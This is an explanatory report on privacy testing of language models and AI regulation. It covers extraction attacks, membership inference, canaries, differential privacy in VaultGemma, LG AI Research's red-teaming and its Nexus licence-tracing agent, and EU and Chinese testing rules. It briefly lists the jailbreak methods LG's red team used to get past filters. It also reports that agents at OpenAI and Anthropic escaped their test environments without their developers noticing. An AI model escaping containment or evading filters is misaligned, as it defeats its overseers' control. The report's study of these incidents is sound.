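The Opinion relies partly on criteria from 2014, which the EDPB has begun to update. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), released for consultation in July, proposes three criteria. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* summarises them: the data contain no unique combination of attributes belonging to one person, no record that someone could link to the same person elsewhere, and no basis for a specific and meaningful inference. Data that meet all three are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis. The draft also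 recommends periodic reassessment, because better techniques can make anonymous data personal again. For example, a developer that relied on a 2024 test report in 2026 would not be accounting for attacks developed in between.

### Extraction, membership inference and planted markers

In an extraction test, testers may give the model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. They can also let it write freely, then check its output for matches with the training data. The usual measure is the share of attempts that produce a match.

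In the best-known example, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). Some contained real people's contact details. Earlier methods had recovered very little, so a developer who tested only with them could have honestly reported little leakage until someone found a better attack. In 2025, researchers were still extracting long passages of books from commercial models.

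In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma family of downloadable models on about a million samples of training data. They gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a sample and compared the next 50 it produced with the original text. They counted exact matches and near matches that differed by up to 10%. All the Gemma models with ordinary training had memorised a detectable amount, although newer ones had memorised less.

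This rate doesn't distinguish between a standard software licence and a home address, so to assess privacy, someone has to find the matches that are about people. A failed extraction also doesn't rule out that another prompt would work, or that the model would reveal the same fact in different words.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, even if the model never repeats it. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a developer trained a model only on letters to people in debt, knowing that the data included a letter to a particular person would reveal that they had owed money.

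Models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they haven't seen. To check whether a record was in the training data, a tester measures how well the model predicts it, compares the score with what would be expected for an unseen record, and guesses that the model trained on it if the score is high enough. A good report gives both the share of training records the test catches and the share of unseen records it wrongly flags.

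Suppose testers try an attack on 1,000 customer emails that a model was trained on and 1,000 that it wasn't. The attack flags 50 of the first group and ten of the second as training data, so it catches 5% of the training emails with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Now suppose an attacker has 10,000 emails, of which only 100 were used in training. At the same rates, the attack would flag about five training emails and 99 others, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct.

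Outsiders rarely know the false-alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that measuring it properly would require a comparable model trained without the record, which outsiders can't produce for a large commercial system. Someone who suspects a company of training on their emails therefore can't prove it with such an attack. An attack that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because a stronger one may succeed, and an average over thousands of ordinary records can hide a few unusual ones that are easy to detect.

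The third test avoids some of this uncertainty because the developer prepares it before training, by planting marker strings, often called canaries, in the training data. A canary might be an invented customer with a random six-digit code. After training, testers rank all million possible codes by the probability the model assigns to each. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure called exposure, which is log₂ of the number of possible codes minus log₂ of the planted code's rank. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000 − log₂ 1, or about 20. A code the model hasn't learned would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1.

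A single marker could rank high by luck, so a sensible test uses many. The developer can plant some once and others ten or a hundred times to find out how often a marker must appear before the model memorises it. Even if none has high exposure, real records may not be equally safe, because their wording is different and they may appear more often. The furniture retailer can't run this test on the model it rents, because the developer has already trained it, but it could plant markers in any data it later uses to customise the model.

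### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Tests look for leaks in a model that already exists, whereas differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training process. The EDPB names it as an example of a technique regulators should look for. The guarantee is:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

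- *D* is the training data, and *D′* is the same data with one protected unit removed or blanked out.
- *M* is the training process, which includes deliberate randomness, so *M(D)* is the model it produces from *D*.
- *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal a certain phone number.
- *P* is the probability of a result, given the randomness in training.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number *e* is about 2.718.
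- *δ* (delta) is a small extra allowance, usually far below one in a million.

The inequality must hold for every possible *S*, and it must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped.

Suppose one of the training emails contains a customer's phone number. If the developer had left the email out, there would still have been a one-in-a-million chance that the resulting model would give the number, by a lucky guess, in answer to a certain question. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including the email can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 8, the ceiling is about 0.3%. With ε = 16, the formula gives a ceiling above 100%, so it guarantees no protection in this example. Customers therefore need to know a company's ε to judge how much protection its differential privacy offers.

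The guarantee also limits membership inference. If *S* is the set of all models that would lead an attacker to say "used", then with ε = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no attack can catch more than about 7.4% of used records. The attack on the customer emails, which caught 5%, would be within that limit. Differential privacy at this setting therefore makes the attack much less reliable but still possible.

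Developers usually achieve the guarantee by changing how they train the model. At each training step, the software calculates how each example would change the model, caps the size of that change, combines the changes and adds random noise. The cap stops an unusual email from having a large effect on the model, and the noise hides much of the effect it still has.

The guarantee's main advantage over testing is that it covers every attack on the finished model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. However, it holds only if the software implements the mathematics correctly. Testing can reveal a mistake in the software by showing that planted markers leak more than the formula allows.

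### VaultGemma's settings and their cost

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha and colleagues report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Private training needs very large batches to work well, so each of the 100,000 training steps used an average of about 518,000 text sequences. Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation in VaultGemma using the extraction test that had found it in the other Gemma models.

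The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 800 words, not a person or even a document. Google's software packed short documents together and split long ones. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Each copy of a repeated sequence counts as a separate unit.

The guarantee is weaker for someone whose details appear in more than one sequence, because the standard calculation multiplies ε by the number of sequences. If the phone number is in three sequences, ε rises from 2 to 6, and the one-in-a-million chance can rise to about 400 in a million. If it is in seven, ε is 14 and the ceiling exceeds 100%. The real risk is probably much smaller, because the formula describes the worst case. But the EDPB's test applies to every person, so a regulator would still need to ask about people who appear in many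 documents. A developer could treat all of one customer's emails as a single unit, which would protect the customer better but usually require more noise or more data.

Some developers apply differential privacy only when they customise an existing model. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because it doesn't protect the data used in the original training. If the retailer customised its rented model on customer emails with differential privacy, the guarantee would cover those emails but not the ones the developer had bought from a broker.

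Differential privacy also made VaultGemma less capable. The table shows its scores out of 100 alongside those of OpenAI's much older GPT-2 and a similar-sized Google model without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
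| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier. That seems fair overall, although VaultGemma did clearly worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Gemma 3 had a newer training recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

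A private model may also make up more facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. VaultGemma's articles were less accurate than those of Google's ordinary Gemma models. The researchers also customised an older model, GPT-J, on new Wikipedia articles. On topics in AI, the share of supported claims was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The drop from 37.7% to 33.8% was too small to rule out chance when they averaged by topic, but people who checked a sample also found more errors in the private model's articles.

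Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times in the training data before a private model learned it. When the models hadn't learned a fact, they often made something up instead of leaving it out. The researchers didn't test for false statements about private individuals, but their results give developers good reason to do so, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate as well as lawfully processed.

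### Duties that no attack can discharge

Even a perfect result in every leak test would leave most of a developer's privacy duties unmet. The second column lists evidence a careful developer might keep, but it is not an official list.

| Duty | Evidence of compliance | What a leak test can add |
|---|---|---|
| Have a lawful basis for using the data | A written assessment covering each source | Some evidence about the risks to people, but no legal basis |
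| Tell people about the use | The notice, or reasons why individual notice was impossible or disproportionate | Nothing |
| Correct false data | A log of requests and the changes made | Whether the model still gives the false answer to the questions tried |
| Delete data when the law requires it | Records of deletion from files and backups, and a decision about models already trained | Whether testers can still extract the data |
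| Keep data no longer than necessary | A deletion schedule and proof that staff followed it | Nothing |

For the first duty, private companies that collect training data from the web often rely on "legitimate interest". The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) says that a company must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. People have a right to object if the company relies on this basis. The company needs a further legal ground for sensitive data, such as health records, and Hunton notes that the draft gives no general exemption for collecting such data by accident.

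The draft recommends work that a red team would never see. Before collecting anything, a company could consider using synthetic data, set precise criteria, and exclude certain types of site, including those that clearly oppose scraping. To keep personal data accurate, the EDPB recommends using reliable sources, timestamping the data, and checking it before training. These duties also matter to a company that hires another to do its scraping.

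Deleting personal data is as difficult as deleting copyrighted text, because removing a person's email from the training files doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. An extraction test can show that the model still reproduces the email, but it can't show that the company has deleted every copy from its servers.

However, the EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't make later use of the model unlawful, provided that use involves no personal data. Regulators could still act over the training itself. If the model isn't anonymous, a company that uses it should check, to an appropriate degree, whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. The furniture retailer should therefore ask where the developer got its data and whether a regulator or court has found against the developer, neither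 of which a low leak rate would show.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

In a decision dated 2 November 2024, the Italian privacy regulator, the Garante, found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had failed to inform users properly, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). Leak tests could hardly have prevented either breach. The Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

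The Garante also said that OpenAI had failed to notify it of a data breach on 20 March 2023. According to PPC Land, the breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. The titles leaked from the service, not from the model's memory of its training data. A test of the model's training data would have missed the leak, and it could not have shown whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training or had reported the breach.

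The Court of Rome suspended the order on 21 March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case entirely on jurisdiction and didn't examine the alleged breaches. The court held that Italy had lost the power to judge OpenAI once the company set up in Ireland in 2024, according to PPC Land.

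Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in Ireland normally answers to the Irish regulator for cross-border processing. The same regulator had asked for the Opinion. No court has decided in this case whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for its training, so neither the annulled fine nor the judgment proves whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Personal data in the tests themselves

Privacy tests can themselves expose personal data. When testers extract a real phone number from a model, their log then contains it. They may have to compare the number with the training data to confirm that it belongs to a real person, and they may send a copy to an automated judge run by another company. Even failed attacks can leave personal data in the log if the testers used real names or customer emails in their prompts.

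The furniture retailer avoided much of this by testing on made-up orders. If it had sent real customer records to an outside testing firm working on its instructions, both companies would have had to treat them as personal data. The EDPB gives a nearly identical example, in which an online retailer sends parts of its customer records to an agency for analysis. When the agency works on the retailer's behalf, whether the records are personal data depends on whether the retailer can identify the customers. Removing the names might not help, because the retailer could still identify them.

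Testing on live data may still be necessary when made-up records would miss the fault. In that case, the retailer should use as few records as possible, limit who can open them, and agree with the testing firm on a deletion date. The firm's promise not to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB warns against treating a contract like a legal prohibition and says contract terms should only supplement technical protections.

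These limits conflict with the need for good evidence. The retailer needs detailed logs to show that a failure was real and that its fix worked, and a regulator may ask for them years later. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the prompt, the model version, the date and the verdict, but replace the leaked phone number with a label such as "real customer's number, confirmed". The retailer could keep the original number in a restricted file until the retest and then delete it. It would also need to have the testing firm and any company that ran the automated judge delete their copies.

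## LG AI Research: red-teaming and data checks in one company

LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean LG group, develops EXAONE, a family of language models that anyone can download. It red-teams its models and checks the legal status of their training data. Its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) covers both.

### Who does what

A committee of executives makes the final decisions on ethical questions. An AI Ethics Office coordinates the work across the company, and an AI Safety Task Force, with specialists in ethics, policy, models and products, carries out the safety measures. Lawyers make the final decisions on legal risks in training data, but the organisation chart doesn't show their place in this structure.

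LG also puts its AI projects through an ethical impact assessment. The project team answers a survey, identifies possible harms and plans a remedy for each, with a priority, a person responsible and a deadline. When the project ends, LG checks whether the team did what it planned. In 2025, teams identified 219 risks across about 60 projects. Data accounted for 60% of them, and copyright in training data alone for 13%.

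LG says teams carried out 82% of the remedies. The published percentages imply that they dealt with 180 of the 219 risks and left 39 open, including 19 about data. LG says that some projects were postponed and that it has carried the open risks over to later projects. It doesn't say how many of the 39 had the highest priority, or whether any involved copyright.

The count also depends on whether teams notice their own risks. Researchers told LG that some survey questions were ambiguous, and one hoped the assessment would feel less like a formality. From 2026, LG plans to assess high-risk projects more strictly and shorten the process for the rest.

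### The taxonomy and the red team

LG bases its red-teaming on its Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy, or K-AUT, a list of 226 risks. Of these, 55 concern human rights and dignity, 75 concern social order, and 36 are emerging dangers such as loss of control over AI. The other 60 are sensitive subjects in Korea, such as disputed history and relations with North Korea. Each risk has five criteria, and an answer that violates any of them counts as inappropriate.

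Internal testers and outside specialists attacked the models in six languages. They adopted personas, led conversations gradually towards a harmful answer, hid bad intentions in innocent contexts, and used unusual characters or switched languages to get past filters. LG added the new types of risk they found to the taxonomy, and used the weaknesses they recorded to train EXAONE to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely.

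LG doesn't say how many attacks the testers made or how many succeeded, before or after this training. Its main evidence that the models are safe is a benchmark score.

### LG's own benchmark

The benchmark, KGC-SAFETY, has 2,260 test items, or ten for each risk in the taxonomy. K-EXAONE, a large model LG released in January 2026, scored 96.1%. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5%, and two Chinese models scored 73.0% and 66.2%. K-EXAONE and gpt-oss-120b tied on social order, and K-EXAONE's lead was biggest on the Korean subjects, at 94.3% to 86.3%. A company with Korean customers has good reason to test those subjects, since a general benchmark may leave them out.

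LG AI Research presents the result under the heading "Independent Validation", but the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) labels the benchmark "in-house". LG wrote the taxonomy, built the test from it, scored the test, and trained its models on weaknesses its red team had found using the same taxonomy. A high score is so good evidence that K-EXAONE meets LG's standards on LG's questions, but weaker evidence that it is safe in general. If the score is the share of items answered appropriately, K-EXAONE failed about 88 of them. LG doesn't say in its accountability report how serious those failures were. The news outlet Digital Today gives K-EXAONE's score as 97.83, an unexplained difference from LG's figure, although its figures for two of the rivals match LG's.

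A second benchmark, ROK-Fortress, covers geopolitically sensitive subjects. LG published scores on both in the model card for K-EXAONE's successor, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*.

| Model | KGC-SAFETY | ROK-Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |

K-EXAONE beat Qwen3.5 on LG's own benchmark, with 96.1%, but scored 25 points below it on ROK-Fortress. The first result alone gave no reason to expect the second. K-EXAONE 2.0 did much better on ROK-Fortress, but LG AI Research's announcement gives only the average of its two scores, 94.6, so readers can't see the gap between them.

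### How Nexus traces a dataset

*Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes EXAONE Nexus, an AI agent that investigates where a dataset came from and whether a company may train on it. A user supplies the dataset's web address. One part of the system follows links to find related pages, papers and licences. A second part reads them and lists the dataset's licence terms and its sources, including any AI models or software that helped to produce it. Nexus then repeats this for each source, and for each source's sources, until it finds no more.

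A third part, which LG trained on examples labelled by lawyers, scores the dataset and every source on 18 criteria. These include whether the licence allows commercial use and changes to the data, when the licence expires, how the original collector got the data, and whether the data contain personal information. The scores lead to one of seven ratings, from A-1 to C-2. In general, a company can use A-rated data commercially and B-rated data only for internal research, and it shouldn't use C-rated data at all. A very low score on certain criteria limits the rating, however good the other scores are.

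Nexus gives each dataset two ratings. The individual rating is based only on the dataset's own terms. The aggregate rating uses the lowest score on each criterion from the dataset or any of its sources.

Suppose the developer of the furniture retailer's rented model finds a collection of customer-service conversations online under an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Nexus traces the conversations to an older collection, which was licensed only for non-commercial research and includes customers' names. The scores in this invented example follow LG's rules.

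| Criterion | New collection | Older source | Score for aggregate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the data | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Permission to change the data | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Personal information | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The 3 for permission limits the aggregate rating to B-2, and the 1 for personal information lowers that limit to C-2. A developer who read only the MIT licence would have thought the dataset was fit for commercial use. The dataset's compiler couldn't give away rights that belonged to the owner of the older collection, so the new licence didn't remove the old restriction.

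Nexus is less strict when information is missing. If it can't determine whether a dataset contains personal information, the dataset scores 4 out of 5, the same as one whose user plans to replace the names with codes. Kim and colleagues say Nexus collects sources, licence terms and general descriptions of the data. They don't mention it searching the records, so it could easily miss phone numbers that nobody had documented. A good rating therefore can't show that a company has met its privacy duties.

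### Licences that don't match their sources

Kim and colleagues used Nexus on 3,612 datasets. They took 3,000 from the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models, and 612 from an earlier audit. Nexus followed the sources to 17,429 separate items but found licence terms for only 8,072, mostly because the rest had none online. The longest chain of sources had 16 steps.

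Judged by their own terms alone, 2,852 datasets were suitable for commercial use. When Nexus included the terms of their sources, only 605 (21%) were. The study's counts suggest that all 2,852 had at least one source, so the 21% probably doesn't apply to datasets that weren't built from others.

No court has ruled on these datasets, and the 21% figure depends on LG's criteria. The lowest-score rule is also cautious. If the compiler in the example had removed every customer's name, the new collection would still inherit the low score for personal information. Some of the other 79% may therefore be usable, so it makes sense for a lawyer to review a dataset's rating before a developer rejects it.

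Other researchers have found that licence labels are unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), the audit that supplied LG's 612 datasets, found that 66% of the Hugging Face licence labels it examined fell in a different category of use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and many labels were too permissive. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models on Hugging Face came with both the licence text and the notices that permissive licences require, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

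The problem continues after training. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets to models and then to applications. Permissive licences survived the whole way 95.1% of the time, but every type of licence that imposes obligations survived less than 7% of the time. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. By LG's reasoning, customers can't tell from that licence alone whether LG had permission to use all the training data.

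### What the 81% and the 45-fold speed measure

LG says Nexus traces data with 81% accuracy, compared with 64% for lawyers, and works 45 times faster. The figures come from a test on 216 datasets drawn at random from the 1,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Five legal experts produced the answer key by searching for each dataset's sources and licence terms, then discussing their findings.

Kim and colleagues scored each list of sources by dividing the number of sources in both the list and the answer key by the number in either. Nexus scores 80% if it finds four of a dataset's five sources, and also if it finds all four sources of a dataset but adds a wrong one. The wrong source may waste a lawyer's time, but the missing one may have a licence that forbids training. The 81% average doesn't show how often each mistake occurred.

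Nexus scored 95.8% at finding licence terms, compared with 87.7% for the lawyers. LG AI Research describes Nexus's 17-point lead in finding sources as "more precise risk detection", but the test can't support that claim because it didn't check whether Nexus's risk ratings were right.

The comparison also covers only lawyers working alone. LG divided the 216 datasets among five lawyers, who had at least 20 hours of training in similar work, and they scored 64% against an answer key from experts who pooled their results. A group of lawyers may still be the best choice for a very important dataset.

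The speed figure is based on 53.1 seconds per dataset for Nexus and 2,418 seconds, or about 40 minutes, for a lawyer. *Unveiling NEXUS* (Sohn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a review at $0.29, more than 700 times cheaper than an expert. But LG's lawyers still make the final judgement. If a lawyer spent ten minutes checking each result, the process would be only about four times as fast as a lawyer working alone.

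### The claim that LG checks all its data

According to Digital Today, LG says it conducts data compliance evaluations for all of K-EXAONE's training data. LG could support that claim with a complete list of the data and a record of each check, but it would be much harder to show that the checks found every problem.

Suppose 1,000 datasets each have one source that forbids commercial use, and Nexus has an 81% chance of finding any given source. It would miss about 190 of those sources. If each one were two steps away, Nexus would first have to find the dataset in between, so its chance would fall to 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%, and it would miss about 340. A lawyer with a 64% chance of finding each source would miss about 360, even at one step. Nexus can be a better first check than a lawyer and still miss many restricted datasets. These figures are only illustrative, because the published 81% isn't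 exactly the chance of finding a source.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread through the chain and that their ratings don't account for uncertainty. An A rating based on a full set of documents looks the same as one based on a few uncertain guesses.

The accuracy test also covered only popular public datasets. LG trained K-EXAONE on 11 trillion tokens, including web text, synthetic text and material from a Korean public agency. Nexus may be more or less accurate on these sources. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* has one paragraph on data compliance, which says LG reviews data throughout collection and training but gives no results.

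LG AI Research is more careful in the model card for K-EXAONE 2.0, where it says it makes every effort to exclude personal and harmful information but that "some problematic content may still be included". LG's published evidence supports that statement better than it supports a claim that its data are free of legal problems.

### What LG publishes about each kind of check

| | Red-teaming | Data checks | Impact assessments |
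|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of testing | Six languages and 226 kinds of risk; number of attacks not given | 3,612 public datasets; number of LG's own training datasets not given | About 60 projects |
| Severity | Not given | Ratings for public datasets, but no breakdown for LG's training data | Four priority levels, without the number of risks at each |
| Fixes | Additions to the taxonomy and further training; no success rates before and after | Removal of risky data; amount not given | 180 of 219 risks dealt with |
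| Failures left open | Not given | Not given | 39, with general reasons |

LG discloses much more about how well its data tool, Nexus, works than about how well its red team does. Outsiders can read how Kim and colleagues tested Nexus, dispute the scoring and repeat the test on other datasets, but they can't do this for the red-team exercises. However, the Nexus study concerns public datasets in general, so readers don't know what either kind of check found for LG's own models.

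The impact assessments come closest to a useful public record, because LG counts the risks it identified and the remedies it completed. LG could publish a similar table for red-teaming without describing any attack in detail. The number of serious failures still unfixed at release would be especially useful, since people had downloaded EXAONE models more than 8.8 million times by December 2025 and LG can't repair those copies.

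LG AI Research is an authorised assessor for an AI ethics certificate from the IEEE, an international engineering body, and it assessed a home hub made by its sister company LG Electronics. *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities*, published by the IEEE Standards Association, says the association then ran its own independent review. LG describes no similar review of its red-teaming or of Nexus. Outside specialists took part in the red-teaming, but the accountability report doesn't name them or publish their findings.

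### From a leaked passage to its source

If a red team gets a model to recite a stranger's email, the people who check the data should find out which training file it came from, whether the company had permission to use that file, and which other models trained on it. Nexus's map of sources could help with the later steps, but it starts from a dataset, so the company would also need a searchable index of its training text to trace the email to the right dataset.

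Without that search, the company might only train the model to refuse the request. LG says it uses red-team findings to train refusals, and this works well for many harmful requests. For a leaked email, though, refusal training has the same limits as an output filter, because it doesn't remove the data or any liability for collecting them.

The data reviewers should also share their results with the red team. One of Nexus's 18 criteria is how likely a model is to produce something close to its training data, and the score is low when a language model may repeat phrases from the original. Another covers personal information, which prompt injection could expose, according to the criterion's explanation. The red team could use a low score on either to decide where to look for leaks. If they searched thoroughly and found none, the reviewers would have some evidence that the risk was lower than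 Nexus had estimated.

LG AI Research describes how red-team findings lead to changes in the taxonomy and to new training, and how teams arranged compliance reviews of individual datasets after impact assessments raised copyright concerns. It doesn't mention any case of a leaked passage prompting a data review, or of a data rating prompting a red-team test. Staff may well exchange this information informally, but the listed members of the model safety task force include no lawyers or data reviewers, so someone may have to take the initiative to share it each time.

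LG U+, the group's telecoms company, comes closest to formally bringing red-teaming and data checks together. Before it approves an AI service, business staff complete a 40-item checklist and testers try to make the service fail. Reviewers consider both results together and can ask for repairs. The legal and information security departments also check compliance and privacy. The description of this process doesn't mention tracing leaked text to its source, but the review would be a sensible place to require it because reviewers already see both sets of results.

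## Testing duties in EU, Chinese and US state law

LG reviews its models and data voluntarily and can change how it does so, but developers have less choice where the law requires testing. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to test them by attacking them and to report to a regulator. A Chinese national standard sets sample sizes and pass marks for both training data and models' answers. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. How much outsiders can rely on the results depends on who sets the test, who sees the outcome and what happens to a company that fails.

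### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to find and reduce systemic risks. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines these as risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which could affect the EU market, public health, security or fundamental rights and spread through the products built on those models.

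The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. The furniture retailer has no duty under Article 55, though the developer of its rented model may. A leaked customer address would hardly count as a systemic risk, so the developer could comply without testing for such leaks.

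Article 55 doesn't specify how many attacks to run or what success rate is acceptable. It doesn't mention outside testers either, and a recital to the Act refers to "internal or independent external testing", so a developer could probably meet the duty with its own red team.

### The code's safety chapter

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice is much more specific. A developer that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot, because the Frontier Model Forum says few outside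 organisations can do such work.

Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, covering the tests, the results and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risks. After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

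Under the code, each developer defines acceptable risk for itself. The AI Office can question that definition, but the code sets no common threshold that models must meet. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern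 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests dated 29 August. One went to developers and covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training data summaries required by Article 53. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August and says that developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which would give it evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's account.

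Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act obliges developers to have outside experts test very capable models, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Her description goes further than the text of Article 55. She may have been treating the code as the normal way to comply, but a developer that hasn't signed it could reasonably dispute her reading.

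Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November about the models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them took place in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Both companies had filed reports, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A duty to report can't reveal incidents that the developer hasn't noticed, such as the one Anthropic missed when it first searched its transcripts.

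It isn't settled whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the first test of the rules, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models were being tested when they attacked. But Article 55 expressly requires developers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development. The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that the developer sells in Europe than for one that never leaves the laboratory.

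In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents might amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

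### China's sample sizes and pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025; GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public, a much wider group than the developers of a few very large models, and mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The organisations that helped to draft it include some of the companies it applies to, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

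The letters "GB/T" mark a standard as recommended, not mandatory. This standard still carries weight because it supports the filing process through which regulators review public AI services. According to a guide from Tech Jack Solutions, a recommended standard becomes binding in practice once regulators refer to it in enforcement.

The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. Some would cover political speech that is lawful in other countries, so a high score partly measures compliance with Chinese censorship. The main numerical checks are as follows.

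| What the reviewer checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful material in training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| The same, by keywords or classifiers | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Personal information in training data | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal ground for every item that contains any |
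| Licences of open-source datasets | 10% of the datasets | Compliance or written permission for every dataset |
| Source records for data the company collected itself | 1,000 items | A record for every item |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% acceptable each time |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
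| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

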